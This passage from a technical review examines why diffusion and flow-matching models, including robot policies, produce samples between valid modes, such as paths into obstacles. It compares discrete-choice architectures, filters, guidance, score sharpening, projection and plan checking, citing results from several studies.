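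Lazzati and colleagues describe a clear example of such a pause in LIBERO. Before opening a drawer, the demonstrator stops at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure the grip is secure. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current observation cannot tell whether to wait or pull. Both actions are valid for nearly the same observation. An action halfway between them is a slow pull, which is often less dangerous than driving into an obstacle.

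### Do benchmarks understate real variety?

Benchmark demonstrations are probably more uniform than the data used to train large robot models. Lazzati and colleagues used a Robomimic dataset in which one experienced operator recorded all 200 demonstrations of each task, and such an operator is likely to settle on one way of doing each task. Large models learn from many operators with different habits. Ai and colleagues considered the risk of averaging serious enough to label their data by speed and quality.

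Pan and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may matter because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so a dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The network can then fit each action as a response to some small visual difference. If sparse data explain the missing modes, more demonstrations of the same situations should make the modes more visible. However, larger models also receive more context, such as detailed instructions and several camera views, which can reduce the number of valid actions for each input.

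Jia, An and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position in *MARS Policy*, arguing that a robot needs several modes only at certain moments, such as at a junction, and that random latents make learning harder everywhere else. Their policy starts from a mixture of Gaussian noise and the robot's recent actions. A small network learns to add more noise where demonstrators with similar recent actions went on to do different things.

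Jia and colleagues report that, on four physical tasks, their method had a 16.67% higher average success rate than ordinary flow matching and 83.2% less delay in computing actions. Their test tasks included picking up a cup by its handle or its rim. The results support the idea that choices matter at particular moments, but they don't show how many failures came from samples between modes.

We also can't estimate how common such choices are from tasks that researchers designed to contain them. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), for example, a humanoid robot puts a banana on a plate and a can in a bin, and each task has 80 demonstrations, half done one way and half another. This is a good test of whether a policy can learn both ways, but in everyday data the split might be 95 to 5, or every operator might do the task the same way.

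Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets contain as few modes as the simulated benchmarks. Pan and colleagues leave open how far their conclusions extend to large-scale pretraining, and how much multimodality appears when one policy learns many tasks. An estimate for a large dataset would be most useful if it reported the decision points with the most modes separately, since an average over all states can hide them.

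### How to trace a failure to a bridge sample

Neither Datres and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues traced failures of a robot in everyday use to bridge samples. To do so, an operator could store each observation and the latent used to generate each action chunk. After a collision, the operator could generate thousands of new chunks from the same observation without moving the robot. If 1% of them fell in the gap, 10,000 chunks would contain about 100 bridge samples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

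If the new chunks formed two groups of valid routes and the chunk that caused the collision lay between them, it would probably be a bridge sample. Changing its latent slightly in opposite directions should then produce a route from each group. If all the chunks formed one group and the bad one lay just outside it, poor precision would be a better explanation. If every chunk led into the obstacle, the policy had either averaged the routes or failed to detect the obstacle. To tell which, the operator would have to check what the policy does when the obstacle is clearly visible.

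## Can a generator be built to jump between modes?

A generator can jump between modes if it first chooses a mode at random from a list and then uses continuous noise only for the details. In the left-or-right problem, it could toss a coin and draw a Gaussian number z. For heads, the offset is 1 + 0.1z, and for tails it is −1 + 0.1z. This reproduces the demonstrators' distribution exactly, so the robot hits the obstacle in about one run in 3.5 million. Each of the two maps from z to the offset has a steepness of 0.1, while a single continuous map would need a steepness of at least 5.2 × 10²⁰ to produce the same distribution.

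The seam disappears because the coin has no continuous path from heads to tails. The coin can also replace many of the sampling steps. If the data are exactly −1 and +1, one full step of the exact flow without the coin sends every latent x to zero. If the coin has selected +1, the exact flow's starting velocity is 1 − x, so one full step takes every x to +1.

### Noise in several pieces

One option is to replace the single Gaussian latent distribution with a mixture of Gaussians, ideally with one component per mode. Suppose the components have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the generator is a ramp with a slope of 5. Latents between −0.1 and +0.1 still send the robot into the obstacle, but only 0.12% of draws fall there, compared with 8.0% for a single standard Gaussian. Some draws still fall there because the tails of the two components overlap in the middle. To eliminate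 these collisions, the generator must also receive the component's number as an input, so that it can send two latents at the same position to opposite sides of the obstacle.

A mixture helps little if noise and data are paired at random during training, because half of the training paths that start in the left component end on the right. In *Flow Matching for Multimodal Distributions*, Luo, Cole and colleagues instead pair each training example with noise from a component that fits it. In a ten-dimensional test with widely spread modes, the average sampling path was 2.35 long with a single Gaussian, 2.30 with a mixture and random pairing, and 2.00 with a mixture and matched pairing.

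They also prove that the velocity need not be steeper than for one mode alone if the noise and the data have matching, well-separated pieces. With a single cloud of noise and random pairing, the velocity can become arbitrarily steep. The first result assumes bounded pieces that do not overlap, so it does not cover Gaussians.

Luo and colleagues ran their main experiment on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. They converted the photographs into the features of a pretrained vision network, fitted a mixture of 8,192 Gaussians to these features and used the mixture as the noise. After 80 passes through the data, FID (lower is better) was 3.82 instead of 9.33. It fell to 3.18 when the flow also received the index of the mixture component, which they say helps samples near the boundaries between modes.

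But the mixture made the images less varied. Precision rose from 0.71 to 0.81, but recall, the share of real images that closely resemble generated ones, fell from 0.65 to 0.54. *Multimodal base distributions in conditional flow matching generative models* (Josias and Brink) reports the same trade-off on smaller images, using one Gaussian for each class. Neither study counted samples between modes, so the higher precision is only indirect evidence of less leakage.

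The width of the components also matters. Josias and Brink found that wide components merged into almost a single Gaussian, while components that were too narrow could give poorer samples. Even with a mixture, a model trained on CIFAR-10 still gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images, although they had hoped the mixture would make the model assign low likelihood to images unlike its training data.

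A mixture can even make leakage worse if its proportions are wrong. *Switched Flow Matching* (Zhu and Lin, 2024) gives an example where the left piece holds two thirds of the noise but only one third of the data. Trajectories of a single flow cannot cross, so the flow has to split the larger piece of noise. The same would happen to a robot policy if 70% of demonstrators went left in some situation but each component held half of the noise. The border between left and right would run close to the centre of the right-hand component. With the components from the example above, a generator of the same steepness would leak nearly twice as much as with a single standard Gaussian.

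Rejecting some latents can also split the noise. If every z within 0.11 of zero is redrawn before it reaches the generator tanh(5z), the remaining latents form two separate pieces, and none of them leads to the obstacle. If a network instead learns how often to reject each latent, it may still accept a few in the seam, so the seam may only become thinner.

### A separate equation for each choice

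Zhu and Lin consider an extreme case in which all the noise sits at one point, halfway between two equally common outcomes. A differential equation with a smooth velocity has exactly one trajectory from each starting point, so it cannot send half of the probability left and half right. They show that a learned flow would instead move all of it to a single point between the two outcomes. Two equations can reach both outcomes, one with a constant velocity to the left and the other with a constant velocity to the right.

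The sampler draws a value for a switch, draws a starting point from the noise distribution for that value, and follows the corresponding equation to the end with the switch fixed. A single network represents all the equations and takes the switch as an extra input. Trajectories of different equations can cross, unlike trajectories of the same equation. If the data have no labels, a clustering algorithm can supply the switch values.

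Zhu and Lin tested this on CIFAR-10 with noise deliberately split into two Gaussians. Ordinary flow matching had an FID of 94.6. A switch that separated ten groups of images but treated the noise as one piece lowered it only to 75.1. A switch that separated only the two pieces of noise lowered it to 5.2, and one that separated both the noise and the images lowered it to 4.2. The result shows that a switch can handle noise in several pieces, but not that image generators need one, because ordinary flow matching works well on the same images with a single Gaussian, as Zhu and Lin point out.

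The continuously indexed flows of Cornish and colleagues are an earlier version of this idea. They add a random variable u to a normalising flow, and each value of u selects a different invertible map. The maps can come from existing normalising flows, and the model can stack several layers, each with its own u. But u varies continuously in the trained version, so some leakage remains.

### Mixtures in the output

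A mixture density network makes a discrete choice at the output by picking one of several Gaussians and drawing the sample from it. For the obstacle problem, two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, match the demonstrators' distribution exactly.

The remaining leakage comes from the tails of the components. If the network overestimates their standard deviation as 0.25 metres, the edge of the obstacle is two standard deviations from each component's centre, and 2.3% of runs collide with it. With a single component, the best fit is a Gaussian centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of about one metre, and 38% of runs collide.

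A mixture also helps with the purple obstacle, because only the weights of the two Gaussians need to change gradually with the colour. At the halfway shade, the robot goes left half the time and right the other half, and neither Gaussian's centre has to move through the obstacle.

Guilhoto and colleagues compared mixture density networks with flow matching on scientific problems that have several valid answers. In one problem, a hidden parameter determines whether a system settles down or grows without bound, and the model has to predict the possible trajectories. With 50 training examples, the negative log-likelihood on new data was 86 for the mixture density network and 691 for flow matching (lower is better). With 10,000 examples, the two performed similarly.

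In another problem, the task was to infer x from a noisy measurement of x/2 + 0.7 sin(5x), where several values of x can explain the same measurement. The mixture was again far better with 50 examples (2.7 against 16.7), but flow matching was slightly ahead with 500 (0.12 against 0.24). Even with 10,000 examples, the flow put too much probability between the valid answers. The likelihood score hardly reflected this, because it barely penalizes a small amount of probability in a gap.

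The advantage with little data arises partly because a single example from a rare mode directly raises the weight of that mode's component. The number of components was fairly easy to choose. On the sine problem, Guilhoto and colleagues tried 1 to 16 and saw little improvement after about five, but no harm from adding more. Unneeded components usually received almost no weight, though sometimes several shared one mode. Components with a weight below about 1% can be ignored when sampling.

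These problems had few dimensions. For a 120-dimensional action chunk, a network with eight Gaussian components has to output 1,928 numbers if each Gaussian has a separate width for each dimension, and 59,048 if the Gaussians also describe all the correlations between dimensions. With separate widths, the noise at each moment is independent, so sampled routes are jerky. Guilhoto and colleagues consider large, unstructured outputs an open problem for explicit mixtures.

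### Robot policies that choose first

*Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture for whole action chunks but avoids its tails. One pass through the network produces several complete chunks, four in most tests, each with a probability and a width. The policy picks the best-supported chunk and the robot executes its centre, with no random sampling at either step. The policy therefore always makes the same choice for the same observation and history.

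*VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a flow-matching policy several decoders, called experts. A diffusion model draws a latent for the current observation, a second network scores the experts for this latent, and the highest-scoring expert generates the action chunk in one step. The action can therefore jump when a change in the latent changes which expert scores highest.

In *Flowing With Purpose*, Machado, Chapin and colleagues (2026) use a pretrained model to divide the movements in the demonstrations into a fixed number of types. The policy predicts the most likely type from the current observation and starts the flow from a Gaussian noise distribution learned for that type.

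For longer tasks, the choice can be a plan. *Hybrid Diffusion for Simultaneous Symbolic and Continuous Planning* (Høeg, Vaaler and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates a movement together with the plan, a list of symbols such as "pick up", "block A" and "slot 3". At first the movement is pure noise and all the symbols are hidden. Each sampling step removes some noise from the movement and reveals some of the symbols, drawing each from a fixed vocabulary. A single network processes both, so the movement and the plan can influence each other at every step.

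The table compares these policies with ordinary diffusion or flow-matching policies. The Push-T figures are overlap scores. The others are success rates, with partial credit in the simulated tasks and the physical tool-use task of Høeg and colleagues.

| Test | With a discrete choice | Diffusion | Flow matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhai and colleagues, simulated obstacle avoidance | 91% | 89% | 2% |
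| Zhai and colleagues, physical obstacle avoidance | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Høeg and colleagues, three simulated tasks | 79% | 57% | – |
| Høeg and colleagues, physical block sorting | 70% | 20% | – |
| Høeg and colleagues, physical tool use | 60% | 6.7% | – |
| Machado and colleagues, four physical tasks | 86.7% | – | 63.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, Push-T | 91.4 | 87.9 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, LIBERO | 97.25% | – | 96.75% |

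Obstacle avoidance tests leakage most directly and shows the largest difference. Zhai and colleagues saw the flow policy drive straight into obstacles, which they attribute to flow matching averaging velocities. But the exact flow also averages velocities, and it still separates the modes if it takes enough steps. The flow policy was designed to generate an action in a single step, so its failure may be ordinary averaging. The diffusion policy takes several steps and did almost as well as the experts without any discrete choice. The experts' main benefit here may be speed, since they took 14 milliseconds per action and the diffusion policy took 56.

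Zhai and colleagues also replaced the experts with one network of similar total size that received the latent directly. The version with experts did about 26% better on D3IL, the simulated benchmark that includes the avoidance task. This fits the theory, because a single continuous network must map some latents to points between modes, but the gain may also come from the experts being easier to train.

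The block-sorting experiments provide better evidence that the choice should be discrete. Høeg and colleagues trained another diffusion model with the same symbols represented as continuous numbers alongside the movement. It averaged 56% in simulation, no better than the 57% of a model without symbols, so the extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. However, in most of the ordinary policies' failures in physical sorting, the robot moved the blocks competently but left them in the wrong order, rather than colliding with something. These failures are more like the invalid bracket sequences than a path into an obstacle.

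The four tasks Machado and colleagues used, including stacking bowls and putting cans in a bin, provide even less evidence about gaps. Unlike the ordinary flow policy, their policy also learned to predict movement types, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the noise. Because their policy always uses the most likely type, it will tend to take the more common of two routes every time.

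Wu and colleagues tested their method on a task with two separate modes, in which a physical robot could put an object on either of two plates. They trained it on 150 demonstrations for each plate. In 50 trials, it chose the left plate 31 times and the right 19 times, and never put the object down between them. With no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. They didn't compare their method with a flow policy on this task, so we don't know whether the flow policy would have missed the plates. They made that comparison only on two other physical tasks, where the success rates were nearly equal.

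### When the choice goes wrong

A discrete choice removes the seam only if each option contains a single mode. Suppose a clustering algorithm labels 5% of the left-hand routes as "right". The generator for "right" then has to cover both sides of the obstacle, and if it is continuous, it has a seam again. For a given steepness, the minimum leakage, counted over all runs, is about 13% of its value without labels. The seam also returns if there are fewer options than modes.

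Adding more options is safer, but it can still cause problems. Luo and colleagues saw steady gains up to 8,192 components, but Zhai and colleagues found that too many experts made training unstable and reduced performance. They suspect the network could no longer assign the experts well. A robot policy also needs different numbers of options at different moments, since most observations in the common benchmarks have only one valid continuation.

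The choice itself can be invalid. When Høeg and colleagues gave their policy a correct plan, it sorted large numbers of blocks much better than when it had to generate the plan itself. Plans with several symbols are especially likely to be invalid if the sampler reveals two related symbols in the same step. Suppose two arms must pick up two cups, one each. If the sampler draws both choices independently in one step, half of the plans send both arms to the same cup. Revealing one symbol at a time avoids this problem if the network has learned how the choices depend on each other. Symbolic plans also require someone to label the demonstrations, though Høeg and colleagues suggest that demonstrators could describe their actions aloud while recording.

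A valid choice has no effect unless the robot acts on it. In one test, Høeg and colleagues specified that the red block should be on top of the stack. Among the runs that stacked all the blocks, their policy put the red block on top 93% of the time. The two versions with continuous symbols did so 32% of the time, about as often as they would have without the instruction.

A robot that replans also has to keep to the side it chose. If it chooses a side independently and with equal odds for each of four chunks on the way to the obstacle, it stays with one side in only one run in eight. To prevent switching, Wu and colleagues compare the unexecuted part of the previous chunk with the new candidates and favour those that continue it. The policy drops this preference if the current observation strongly supports another candidate.

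On Push-T, their policy scored 77.3 with one candidate and 80.3 with four. Penalizing duplicate candidates during training raised the score to 85.7, and keeping to the previous choice raised it to 91.4. Since Pan and colleagues found only one cluster of actions per observation on this task, these gains may have little to do with gaps between modes.

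## Can a trained model be stopped from producing samples between modes?

Filters, guidance and safety checks can remove many, but not all, of the samples that a trained model produces between modes. But filters also discard good samples, and sharpening the score can cause new errors. The methods that keep a robot out of an obstacle require the obstacle's location.

### Endpoints that settle late

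At each step, a diffusion or flow model predicts the finished sample from the current noisy one. In the exact flow towards modes at −1 and +1, some of these predictions reach a mode much later than others. A sample that starts from the latent 1 has a predicted endpoint of 0.90 at t = 0.5 and 1.00 at t = 0.7. One that starts from 0.001, almost on the border between the two modes, has a predicted endpoint of only 0.04 at t = 0.7, which rises to 0.26 at t = 0.75 and 1.00 at t = 0.8. If the network has smoothed the score, the sampler may finish before such a late prediction reaches a mode.

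Aithal and colleagues saw this difference in trained models. On the one- and two-dimensional data, the predictions for good samples barely changed in the last 20 of 1,000 steps, while those for bridge samples kept moving. Their detector measures the variance of the predictions:

Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) × Σᵢ (x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ − m)²,

where x̂₀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the finished sample predicted at step i, the sum runs over the steps from T₁ to T₂, and m is the mean of these predictions. A filter discards every sample whose variance exceeds a threshold. This costs almost nothing, because the sampler computes the predictions anyway.

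| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three modes on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 modes | 96% | 95% |
| Pictures of shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands test used 88 good and 40 bad images. At these rates, the filter leaves about 71 good and 8 bad images, so the share of bad hands falls from 31% to 10%. When leakage is rare, the filter discards more good samples for each bad one it removes. If 5 in 100,000 samples are bad, a filter that keeps 98% of the good ones discards about 2,000 good samples to remove those 5. Some of these losses are unavoidable because a sample can settle late and still reach a mode, as the one from the latent 0.001 does.

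The filter also seems to need many sampling steps. Triaridis and colleagues tested it on images generated in 25 or 50 steps, after searching for its best settings. Discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed 9 to 18% of the hallucinations, compared with about 10% for discarding images at random. For shapes, Aithal and colleagues measured the variance over 150 of 1,000 steps, which corresponds to only four to eight steps of these faster samplers. On a grid of Gaussians sampled with DDPM, discarding 5% of samples removed 35 to 71% of the hallucinations, depending on how long the model had trained.

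### Steep maps and bending paths

Another way to find the latents that produce samples between modes is to look for where the sample changes quickly as the latent changes. For GANs, Tanielian and colleagues proposed computing the size of the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the sample with respect to the latent, and rejecting the latents where it is largest.

Rejecting latents where the generator is steep can work perfectly for tanh(5z). Its slope at offset x is 5(1 − x²), so the latents with a slope above 3.75 are exactly those whose samples hit the obstacle. The method works less well for the clipped ramp with a slope of 5, which is equally steep everywhere between −1 and +1. Rejecting its steep latents discards 15.9% of draws, and only about half of these would have hit the obstacle.

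In a flow model, the slope of the velocity depends on the variance of the possible endpoints, so a measured slope can be used to estimate that variance, as Rao, Zhao and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026). In the two-point example, the true variance at the centre is 1, but if a network has smoothed the slope there from 890 to 90 at t = 0.9, the estimate is only 0.11. Smoothing therefore makes the seam both wider and harder to detect. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related score, based on the sum of the slopes in all directions, to find ambiguous decisions along a single sampling path.

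Rao and colleagues avoid computing slopes altogether. They show that the velocity along a path changes at a rate of

dv/dt = (dm/dt) / (1 − t),

where m is now the predicted endpoint at time t. A path therefore bends or changes speed only when its predicted endpoint moves. Their measure for a sampler with N steps is

accel = N × Σ‖vₖ − vₖ₋₁‖ / Σ‖vₖ‖,

where vₖ is the velocity at step k. It needs no extra network evaluations.

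They compared this measure with the spread of many action chunks generated from the same observation. Across 12 combinations of robot model and benchmark, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. They then used the measure to detect failures during runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. On average, it caught 66% of failures. A detector trained on recordings of successes and failures caught 68%, and the best method that generated 32 extra chunks per decision caught 60%.

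Some failures did not show up in the bending. In one, a robot told to turn off a burner confidently turned on a different one. Others were small errors in precise tasks, such as pressing a microwave button.

These results do not show that the measure detects bridge samples. In the left-or-right problem, even a valid path first heads towards the centre before turning, so a bent path can indicate a real choice between left and right. Rao and colleagues saw high values where a robot could take several routes through obstacles, but did not check whether the flagged chunks lay between those routes.

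*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) separates uncertainty that more data could reduce from real ambiguity. A detector that measures only the reducible uncertainty could miss samples that fall between two well-demonstrated routes.

### Guidance towards the nearest mode

A sampler can also push samples out of the gap before they are finished. Triaridis and colleagues call their method dynamic guidance. A classifier, trained on noisy samples, picks the most likely mode c\* for the current sample x, and the sampler then uses the score

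ŝ(x) = s(x) + λ ∇ₓ log p(c\* | x),

where s is the learned score and λ sets the strength of the push. The sampler repeats the choice of c\* at each guided step, so the target can change while the sample takes shape.

In the two-point example at t = 0.9, an exact classifier with λ = 1 adds a push of 90 away from the centre, to the right just right of it and to the left just left of it. This jump makes the sampler a discontinuous function of its latent, so the path argument no longer implies that it must produce bridge samples. It can still produce some if the guidance is weak or the classifier is poor.

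The method removed 74% of hallucinations in pictures that should contain only one type of shape and 73% in pictures that should not repeat a shape. It removed 45% in pictures of hands, according to manual labels for 1,000 images with guidance and 1,000 without. Guidance towards a fixed class removed 11% in the pictures with one type of shape and 18% in the hands, but slightly increased errors in the pictures without repeats. A fixed class may not suit the initial noise, so the sampler has to make large corrections, which can overshoot.

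Text-to-image models have no fixed list of classes. Triaridis and colleagues had a language model write more specific versions of a prompt. For "a horse in a field", the versions might have the horse galloping or lying down. Every five steps, a vision-language model chose the version that best matched the unfinished image. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of images that people considered hallucinated fell from 52.7% to 45.3%.

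Bhosale and colleagues argue that dynamic guidance causes mode collapse, because its recall on ImageNet was 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their own method. But the two methods used different base models, and the one Triaridis and colleagues started from had a recall of only 0.26 without guidance. Recall fell to 0.23 at their strongest guidance setting. At half that strength, recall was still 0.26 and precision was higher.

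A different measure of recall did fall, from 0.61 to 0.52, and Triaridis and colleagues acknowledge that guidance produces some classes too often. After they rebalanced the classes, FID improved from 25.6 to 15.5, which suggests distorted proportions more than missing modes. For a robot with two safe routes, taking one too often would matter less than a collision.

### Sharpening the score

Chandran and colleagues do not need to identify the modes. They sharpen the learned score much as photo software sharpens a blurred edge, by subtracting a multiple of its second derivative:

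f_new(x) = f(x) − α × (f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)) / δ².

Here f is the network's noise prediction, which is proportional to the score, δ is a small distance, and α sets the strength of the sharpening. Averaging a gently curved function over a window from x − w to x + w adds about w²/6 times its second derivative, so subtracting the same amount roughly undoes the smoothing. For images, the method estimates the second derivatives from three random perturbations, which takes six extra network evaluations at each sharpened step.

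Sharpening reduced the number of samples between modes from 250 to 28 in 100,000 on one-dimensional data, and from 1,627 to 365 on two-dimensional data. On 1,000 pictures of shapes, the share with a repeated shape fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but the share of blank pictures rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good pictures stayed at 92%, so sharpening replaced one kind of invalid picture with another.

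Bhosale and colleagues change the training instead. Their variance-guided score modulation adds a penalty to the loss for a score that is too flat:

loss = L_noise + L_var + (ρ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) × E[1/(‖J‖² + η)].

L_noise and L_var train the network to predict the noise and the variance of each denoising step. J contains the derivatives of the score, η is a small constant, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor 1/√(1 − ᾱₜ) grows as the noise disappears, so the penalty is strongest near the end of sampling. The table shows the share of samples that were hallucinated, for models that work directly on coordinates or pixels.

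| Data | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three modes on a line | 0.0052% | 0.0027% |
| Grid of 25 modes | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| Hands, first comparison | 11.0% | 5.0% |
| Hands, second comparison | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Chessboards | 71.0% | 56.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of about 25% seems to be in percentage points. On shapes, the rate fell by 26.5 points, a 90% reduction from its original value. The grid of Gaussians is a more direct test of leakage between modes, and there the penalty removed only 9% of the bad samples. The two baselines for hands differ by a factor of two, so the size of the improvement on hands is uncertain.

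The large gains on images may have another cause. J takes too much computation to calculate for images, so Bhosale and colleagues replace it with −1/σ², where σ² is the network's predicted variance for a denoising step. This replacement is always negative, but the true score has a steep positive slope in the middle of a gap. On images, the penalty therefore favors confident predictions in general rather than steep transitions between modes. It may still improve the learned score indirectly, since measured score error on hands fell by 29%.

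### Does sharpening bring back memorised examples?

Sharpening could undo the smoothing that lets a model produce new samples, so it might reduce hallucinations but also make the model copy training examples more often.

On Chandran and colleagues' synthetic data, sharpening left the overall distance between the generated and true distributions unchanged or slightly smaller. However, they did not compare samples with training examples, so they did not test for memorisation.

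Bhosale and colleagues counted the valid chess positions each model generated that were not in the training set. Out of 190,000 generated boards, the standard model produced 60,842 such positions and the model with the penalty produced 77,421, so the penalty did not simply replace invalid boards with copies of training positions. But a third model, which learned the variances without the penalty, produced 69,950, so more than half of the gain came from learning the variances. The test treats only exact copies as memorised, so a training position with one pawn moved would count as new.

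### Keeping the robot out of the obstacle

A robot can correct an invalid action before executing it, for example by projection, which replaces the action with the nearest valid one. Soh and Lim suggest projection for tasks with tight tolerances, and it can also move an action out of a gap between modes. For example, an offset of +0.1 metres becomes +0.5, and −0.1 becomes −0.5. The projected offset jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 at zero, so a continuous generator followed by projection need not output actions in the gap.

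A robot following the corrected action would pass the obstacle with no clearance, so the forbidden region needs a safety margin. Finding the nearest valid action chunk is harder than finding the nearest valid number, because every position along the route must be safe.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *UniConFlow*, apply the correction during sampling. They describe each constraint by a function h that is zero or negative when the sample is valid. For the obstacle, we could use h(x) = 0.25 − x². The sampler then follows

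dx/dt = vₜ(x) + u,

where u is the smallest correction that keeps h(x) below a limit that shrinks to zero at t = 1. The starting noise may violate the constraint, and the limit can be loose at first so that the sample stays close to what the model learned. An optimiser computes u at every step.

According to Yang and colleagues, the earlier methods SafeDiffuser and SafeFlow handle only safety constraints such as avoiding obstacles. UniConFlow also requires the motion to follow the robot's dynamics and stay within its motor limits. SafeDiffuser's guarantee requires the sample to be safe from the start, which Gaussian noise usually is not. SafeFlow tightens its constraint over time, but Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing it throughout sampling can push samples away from the training distribution.

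UniConFlow's basic guarantee assumes that a suitable correction exists at every moment. In the obstacle example, this assumption fails at exactly x = 0, because the slope of h is zero there and so no finite correction reduces the violation. Near x = 0, the required correction becomes very large. The constraint can make the seam very thin, much as the exact flow does, but a sampler with finite steps may still overshoot or leave a sample inside the obstacle.

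### Checking plans before acting

A simpler option is to generate an action or plan, check it in a simulator and try again if it fails. Soh and Lim analysed a planner that makes up to q attempts and executes the first plan the checker accepts. If none passes, the robot does nothing. Suppose the checker accepts an invalid plan with probability at most ε. The probability H that the robot executes an invalid plan then satisfies

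H ≤ ε × Σⱼ P(reach attempt j) × (1 − ρⱼ) ≤ qε,

where ρⱼ is the probability that attempt j produces a valid plan. With ε = 1%, the simpler bound qε is 10% for ten attempts and reaches 100% for a hundred.

The risk of an invalid plan getting past a checker depends on how often the generator produces valid plans. The generator tanh(5z) hits the obstacle in 8.7% of runs. If a checker accepts 1% of the bad routes and 95% of the good ones, collisions fall to about 0.1%, however many attempts the robot may make. If only 1% of plans are valid, the same checker accepts more invalid plans than valid ones. About 9% of runs end with an invalid plan if the robot may make up to ten attempts, and about 44% if it may make up to a hundred.

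These figures assume that the checker has the same low error rate for every plan. If it cannot detect a glass door, it will accept every route through that door.

If a task has 50 decisions and the robot has a 90% chance of getting each one right, only about 0.5% of complete plans are valid. Soh and Lim's result implies that getting a valid plan at least 85% of the time would then take at least 165 attempts if the planner does not improve its proposals. With ε = 1%, the bound qε exceeds 100% after 100 attempts.

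If the planner learns enough from each failed attempt to double its share of valid proposals, ten attempts are sufficient to reach the same target with the checker above. The planner can improve this quickly by checking partial plans and discarding all continuations of a bad beginning.

### What each method must know about the gap

The methods differ most in the information they need in advance.

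| Method | Information needed in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Variance filter | A threshold and a range of steps, chosen with the help of labelled samples |
| Jacobian rejection | The share of latents to reject |
| Path bending | Successful runs for setting the alarm threshold (50 in the tests) |
| Dynamic guidance | Classes or clusters that separate the modes, and a classifier for noisy samples |
| Laplacian sharpening | The strength, the distance δ and the noise levels at which to sharpen |
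| Variance-guided score modulation | The strength of the penalty, and data for training or fine-tuning |
| Projection | The set of valid actions |
| UniConFlow | Differentiable formulas for the forbidden regions and the robot's dynamics |
| Plan checking | A test for invalid plans, and a limit on its error rate |

Only the last three methods need a description of what is physically valid. The others rely on the model, its training data or examples of its output. A filter may therefore reject an unobstructed straight route because no demonstrator took it, while a checker with an accurate map would allow it.
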